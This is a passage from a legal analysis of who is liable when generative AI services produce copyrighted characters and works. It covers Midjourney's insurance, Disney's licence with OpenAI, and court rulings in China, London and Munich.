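Another clause lets Midjourney suspend or ban any user "at any time, and for any reason". This may help the studios prove that Midjourney has control over its users, as a similar clause did in the case against Napster.

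### Midjourney's insurers

If Midjourney loses and can't collect from its subscribers, it may turn to insurance. On 7 October 2025, in the Warner Bros. case, it filed a notice of parties with an interest in the outcome. According to the docket on PacerMonitor, the notice named Midjourney's founder, David Holz, along with Landmark American, Lloyd's of London, Continental Casualty, Starstone Specialty, and Relm through Trisura Specialty.

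The Los Angeles federal court requires such a notice to include insurers that *may* have to pay for a judgment or for the defence. The list therefore shows that Midjourney has policies that might apply, but not whether any insurer has accepted the claim or how much cover there is. When several insurers cover one risk, each often covers a different layer, and each higher insurer pays only after the cover below it has run out.

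Insurance affects Midjourney's position more than the studios'. It doesn't make Midjourney any more liable, but it can make a settlement easier to pay. It won't help with an injunction, because an insurer can't comply on Midjourney's behalf. California's Insurance Code also bars insurers from covering a loss caused by the insured's own wilful act, so an insurer has most reason to resist the studios' highest damages claim, which is for wilful infringement. However, copyright law counts recklessness as wilful, and the insurance rule may not go that far.

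The firm with the Spider-Man advertisement may also be insured. Ordinary business liability policies in the United States often cover copyright infringement in the policyholder's own advertising, unless the policyholder knew it was infringing. These policies often exclude advertising agencies, which have to buy separate cover. Some insurers have also begun to add exclusions for generative AI. A policy could be worth more than the indemnity to a firm whose vendor will pay only $10,000.

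### The licence that Disney gave OpenAI

All these arrangements share out the cost of infringement. A licence prevents the infringement, because the owner has given permission.

Disney announced the best-known licence of this kind on 11 December 2025. It agreed to let OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and its image tool, ChatGPT Images, produce more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars*, including Darth Vader, with their costumes, props, vehicles and settings. The licence was to last three years and would not cover actors' faces or voices. Disney also planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI.

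The licence would have settled the Darth Vader case for a Sora user, but it would not have covered a Minion or Shrek, which Universal owns. It might not have covered the firm's advertisement either. The companies described a service for fans making and sharing short videos and never published the full contract, so a business would have been unwise to assume that it could use the results to sell things. The licence also did not extend to other vendors, and Disney continued its case against Midjourney.

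The deal also gave Disney some evidence in that case. A vendor claiming fair use can argue that no licensing market exists for its use to harm, and Disney could now point to one. But the money announced was Disney's investment in OpenAI, so the deal is a poor guide to what a licence to draw Darth Vader should cost.

Disney's deal with OpenAI was also short-lived. In March 2026 OpenAI announced it was closing Sora, and Disney reportedly dropped the investment before any money had changed hands. Midjourney can now argue that the licensing market Disney accuses it of harming has yet to produce a lasting deal. That argument is fairly weak, because OpenAI closed its video service for its own business reasons, and courts weighing fair use consider licences an owner is likely to sell as well as those it has already sold.

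## Answers from courts outside the United States

Courts in China and Germany have decided who is liable for an infringing output, which no American court has done. Three Chinese cases concern characters from television and animation, so they most closely resemble the studios' suits.

### Ultraman in Guangzhou

Ultraman is a giant alien superhero in a Japanese television franchise. SCLA, a Shanghai company, holds the exclusive Chinese licence from the franchise's owner. According to *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement*, an account by the law firm KWM, SCLA found in late December 2023 that a website called Tab would draw the character for anyone who typed "Ultraman". The first picture was identical to one of SCLA's. Users could then generate versions of Ultraman with long hair or in a cartoon style.

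On 8 February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that Tab's operator had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character Ultraman. It presumed that the operator had access to Ultraman because the series is famous and China's big streaming sites carry it. According to Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, the court held the operator directly liable because its system had generated the pictures autonomously in response to users' inputs. The published English translation, *SCLA v AI Company* (Guangzhou Internet Court, 2024), includes a note that this may be the first such ruling against a generative AI service anywhere.

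The operator argued that it hadn't built the model and only passed prompts to another company's model. The court replied that China's 2023 rules on generative AI also apply to companies that offer generation through someone else's program. But the court refused SCLA's request that the operator delete Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had done no training.

SCLA asked for 300,000 yuan, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*, and got 10,000, or about $1,400. The court discussed the operator's fault when it turned to damages, after it had already found infringement. It listed three failures of reasonable care:

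- Tab gave copyright owners no way to complain.
- It didn't warn users against infringing other people's rights.
- It didn't label its pictures as AI-generated.

The missing label has little to do with copyright, since a labeled picture of Ultraman is still a copy. The other two failings are easy to fix, and Midjourney already has a takedown procedure and terms that ban infringement. Under the Guangzhou court's reasoning, those steps might reduce what Midjourney owes, but it would still be the infringer.

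The order about filters is much more demanding. By the time of the trial the operator had blocked some keywords, but others still produced Ultraman. The court ordered it to extend the blocking until no Ultraman-related prompt returned a substantially similar picture. Taken literally, this requires more than filters have achieved in tests, although blocking one character is far easier than blocking the hundreds in the American suits. An order that allows no failures is also hard to reconcile with the court's statements that it didn't want to overburden AI companies and that their duties should be affordable.

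### Add-on models in Hangzhou and Shanghai

Twelve days after winning in Guangzhou, SCLA sued a different kind of service in Hangzhou. Users there uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train add-on files, called LoRAs, that could draw him. They published the add-ons, and other users combined them with the platform's base model to make more pictures. Ultraman add-ons and pictures appeared on the home page and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*.

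In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court decided that the platform was not a direct infringer. Users had supplied the pictures and chosen what to publish, and no evidence showed that the platform had acted jointly with them. The court nevertheless held it liable for contributing to their infringement, because it should have known what they were doing and had not taken reasonable care. Four considerations led to that result:

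1. The platform had adapted open-source models for its customers, sold memberships, and rewarded users for publishing add-ons. A business that profits in this way has to know more about what it carries.
2. Ultraman is famous, and the add-ons' own cover pictures showed him.
3. A generator's outputs are usually too random for a platform to foresee, but an Ultraman add-on produces Ultraman every time.
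4. The platform told users that it wouldn't review their uploads. After SCLA sued, it blocked material and began checking for infringement, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

An American court would probably treat the last point differently because of Rule 407. Even the Chinese courts used the evidence both for and against the platform. SCLA appealed because it also wanted a finding of unfair competition. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court counted the same late precautions in the platform's favour when it rejected that claim in December 2024. The court left the finding of contributory infringement in place.

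SCLA had again asked for 300,000 yuan, and received 30,000. The platform had to delete the infringing pictures and add-ons, but the court refused to make it delete everything connected with Ultraman. *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (蔡 and 邱, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that train models, quotes the court's reason, which was that users may still study and enjoy pictures that they store on the platform and don't circulate. A fan in China with a private picture of Darth Vader therefore has a stronger legal position than one in the United States, who has to rely on fair use, which may not cover private fan art.

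A Shanghai case with similar facts had the opposite outcome. A user named Li captured more than 20 images of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and used a platform's training tool to make two add-ons, which Li published and sold. In November 2025, the Jinshan District People's Court held Li liable but not the platform. The damages were 50,000 yuan, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the result on 29 April 2026.

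The appeal court gave two reasons for clearing the platform. First, the platform had a button for reporting add-ons, reviewed them before publication, and took down the infringing ones when the owner complained. *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, a summary of the first judgment, adds that the platform improved its screening and passed on the owner's notices. Second, the infringement wasn't obvious, because deciding whether Li's pictures were substantially similar to Medusa took some skill.

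The platforms' conduct is a good reason to treat them differently. The second reason is less persuasive, because the purpose of an add-on built to draw Medusa is obvious. If courts give that reason weight, it favours the owners of the most famous characters, since a platform could plausibly fail to notice Medusa but not Darth Vader.

The three cases are easier to reconcile than their results suggest. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, write that Chinese courts agree a platform isn't a direct infringer when users upload the material, write the prompts and publish the results. That describes the Hangzhou and Shanghai cases, where users supplied the character, as in the example of the uploaded Shrek. In the Guangzhou case, the user supplied only the word "Ultraman", and the service supplied everything else. Unlike Midjourney, none of the three defendants had trained a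 general model on pictures it collected itself, and it is difficult to see why doing so would improve a vendor's position.

### The Supreme People's Court's guidance

On 7 September 2026 China's highest court issued guidance to lower courts on AI disputes, including copyright (Article 12). Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, says that nobody escapes liability merely because an AI system made the picture, according to *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (刘, 2026), a newspaper report of the launch. Responsibility should match each party's control and duty of care. To assess this, judges look at the technology and business model, each party's part in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions the parties took and who profited.

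Most of that list would count against Midjourney, because it collected the pictures, runs the model and sells the subscriptions. A platform that hosts other people's add-ons has a better case, as long as it responds to complaints.

The guidance also covers users. Under it, someone infringes if they knew or should have known of an earlier work and generate something substantially similar without an excuse such as fair use. The test is whether the user knew or should have known of the work, not whether they expected to get it. Read literally, this could make someone liable for typing "superhero fight scene" and getting Spider-Man, since nearly everybody has heard of him, but not someone who described a Minion without ever having seen one. A court would probably look for a more sensible reading, or treat an unpublished picture as private enjoyment.

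The rule on evidence helps copyright owners more. An owner has to show that the AI system generated the picture and that the picture is substantially similar to the work. A developer that denies infringing must then produce evidence of where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. Li Jian says the rule exists because outsiders can't get this evidence. After suing Midjourney, Disney and Universal waited more than 15 months for an order requiring the company to hand over its training pictures.

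Platforms still have a safe harbour. Tang Ruoyu, a judge of the Jinshan court, explained in 上观新闻's *AI侵权怎么判？* (2026), a Shanghai news report, that an AI platform owes no compensation if it removes infringing material promptly after a notice. But under article 1197 of China's Civil Code, an online service is jointly liable with a user if it knows or should know that the user is infringing and doesn't take the necessary measures. The guidance has no separate article on this, though the Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee said that judges may apply article 1197 to AI companies that ignore obvious infringement, according to 人民法院报's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), an article in the court system's own newspaper.

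Courts may be more lenient with vendors of downloadable models. 安 (2026) reports in *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* that a court may excuse developers who give away code modules and disclose the modules' functions and risks. The rule's drafters reasoned that such developers earn nothing from the licence and usually can't control what others do with the code. But a complete image model is more than a code module, so it isn't clear that someone who released one would qualify.

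### Getty Images in London

Getty Images sued Stability AI in the English High Court over Stable Diffusion. One of its claims was that several outputs copied particular Getty photographs. Getty dropped that claim before the trial ended. By then Stability had blocked the prompts behind the examples, so Getty already had, in practice, the order it was asking for. Getty also gave up its claim over training because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain.

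The judgment of November 2025 therefore mainly concerns the model file, and doesn't decide who is liable when a British user generates a copyrighted picture. British law makes it an infringement to import or distribute an "article" while knowing that it is an infringing copy. As Clifford Chance explain, Getty used this rule to try to make Stability liable in Britain for a model trained abroad. The judge found that the model didn't store its training pictures, and there was no evidence that it had memorised any particular work, so the file wasn't an infringing copy. In December 2025 the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

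Getty did win a narrow trademark claim, and that ruling is more useful to the studios. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added a distorted Getty or iStock watermark to a picture. Stability argued that users controlled the outputs through their prompts. The judge held Stability responsible because it controlled the training data and could have filtered out the watermarked pictures. No user had asked for a watermark, so this resembles the case where Spider-Man appears in a picture without being requested. Trademark and copyright have different legal tests, but the practical argument about who put the unrequested material in the picture is the same.

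A character's owner would also find it easier than Getty to prove a claim about outputs. A stock photograph of a sunset looks like thousands of others in the training data, so it is difficult to prove that an output came from a particular one. Clifford Chance considers fictional characters the riskiest outputs because the character may itself be a protected work. Disney, for example, wouldn't have to identify which picture of Darth Vader the model learned from.

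If a British court decided that the user made the copy, the studio could still argue that the vendor "authorised" it. No court has applied the rule on authorisation to an AI company in a full judgment. In 1988 the House of Lords held that Amstrad did not authorise home taping by selling a twin-deck cassette recorder, but later judges held that file-sharing websites with search tools and guides to pirated films had authorised their users' copying. The law firm Clifford Chance expects the outcome to depend on how much control the vendor keeps and whether it tried to prevent infringement. A vendor that hosts its service and doesn't filter for characters would have a weak defence on both points.

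### Song lyrics in Munich

A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters. The suit concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced, nearly word for word in places, in response to simple requests.

OpenAI argued, as Midjourney does in California, that users are responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts. The court disagreed, finding that OpenAI's models, not the users, had the decisive influence on the outputs. The prompts were simple and contained none of the lyrics, and OpenAI had chosen the songs as training data and had designed, trained and run the models. The court granted GEMA an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and held it liable for damages.

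The court separately held that the models themselves contained copies. The judges reasoned that a model able to reproduce lyrics almost verbatim must contain them, even if no one could read them in its file. Clifford Chance reports that the court compared this to lossy compression, which shrinks a photograph's file by discarding some detail. The firm criticises the judgment for not clearly separating liability for training, for using the model and for generating outputs, and hopes that an appeal will clarify this.

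The reasoning about responsibility also applies to images with little adjustment. "Darth Vader" is at least as simple a prompt as a request for a song's lyrics, and the user contributes just as little of the protected expression. The reasoning would not apply to a user who uploads a picture of Shrek, because the model would not be the source of the character. It would also be weaker if the user needed hundreds of contrived attempts to get the character.

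In 2025, a Hungarian court referred the same question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose answers bind the courts of every member state. In the case, *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian news publisher complained that Google's chatbot had reproduced parts of its articles. The Hungarian court asked, among other things, whether the chatbot's provider makes a reproduction when a user's instruction refers to an article and the answer displays some or all of it.

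### Statutes and facts

| Case | Who infringed | Deciding reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraman, Guangzhou | The vendor, directly | Its service generated the character | 10,000 yuan and stronger filters |
| Ultraman, Hangzhou | Users, with the platform contributing | The platform should have known and took too little care | 30,000 yuan and deletion |
| Medusa, Shanghai | The user only | The platform took reasonable care | 50,000 yuan |
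| Getty, London | Nobody, on the copyright claim that was left | The model stored no copies | Copyright claim failed |
| GEMA, Munich | The vendor, directly | It chose the training data, built the model and ran it | Injunction, disclosure and damages |

The Munich and Guangzhou rulings are about direct infringement, for which American law doesn't require intent either. They should be compared with the American volitional conduct requirement. Saying that liability depends on care in China, on what is in the system in Germany, and on intent in the United States would mix up two kinds of claim.

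The statutes explain very little of how courts decide who made the copy. The US Copyright Act doesn't mention volition, and German law had a precedent much like the one that protected Cablevision. In a 2009 case about an online video recorder, Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated the customer as the maker of a fully automatic recording. The Munich court still held OpenAI responsible, because a recorder copies a programme that the customer picked from a broadcast, while the lyrics came out of OpenAI's own model. An American judge could draw the same distinction without contradicting *Cox*. The foreign rulings aren't binding in California, but they show that the studios' vending machine argument can win.

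Chinese statute makes online services liable when they should have known of a user's infringement and did nothing, but Congress has enacted no such rule for copyright. Warning letters like those that Disney and Universal sent Midjourney therefore do little to establish contributory liability in the United States after *Cox*, but they could be central to a Chinese case. The two countries' safe harbours also differ. An American company that loses its safe harbour loses only a defence, whereas a Chinese platform can be liable for ignoring a valid notice.

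The courts in Hangzhou and Shanghai applied the same national law but reached different results because the facts differed. Different facts also largely explain why courts in London and Munich disagreed on whether a model contains copies. The London judge had no evidence of a memorised photograph, while the Munich judges had lyrics that the model had reproduced almost in full. The Shanghai appeal court does seem to disagree with the Munich court on the law. It held that using images of Medusa to train an add-on infringes the reproduction right only once the add-on produces a picture substantially similar to her. That disagreement may not matter much for famous characters, because generators produce them so readily.

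Chinese law allowed larger awards in the two Ultraman cases. Courts can award up to 5 million yuan, about $700,000, when neither the owner's loss nor the infringer's profit is clear. The judges chose to award far less, and no more than a tenth of what SCLA had asked for.
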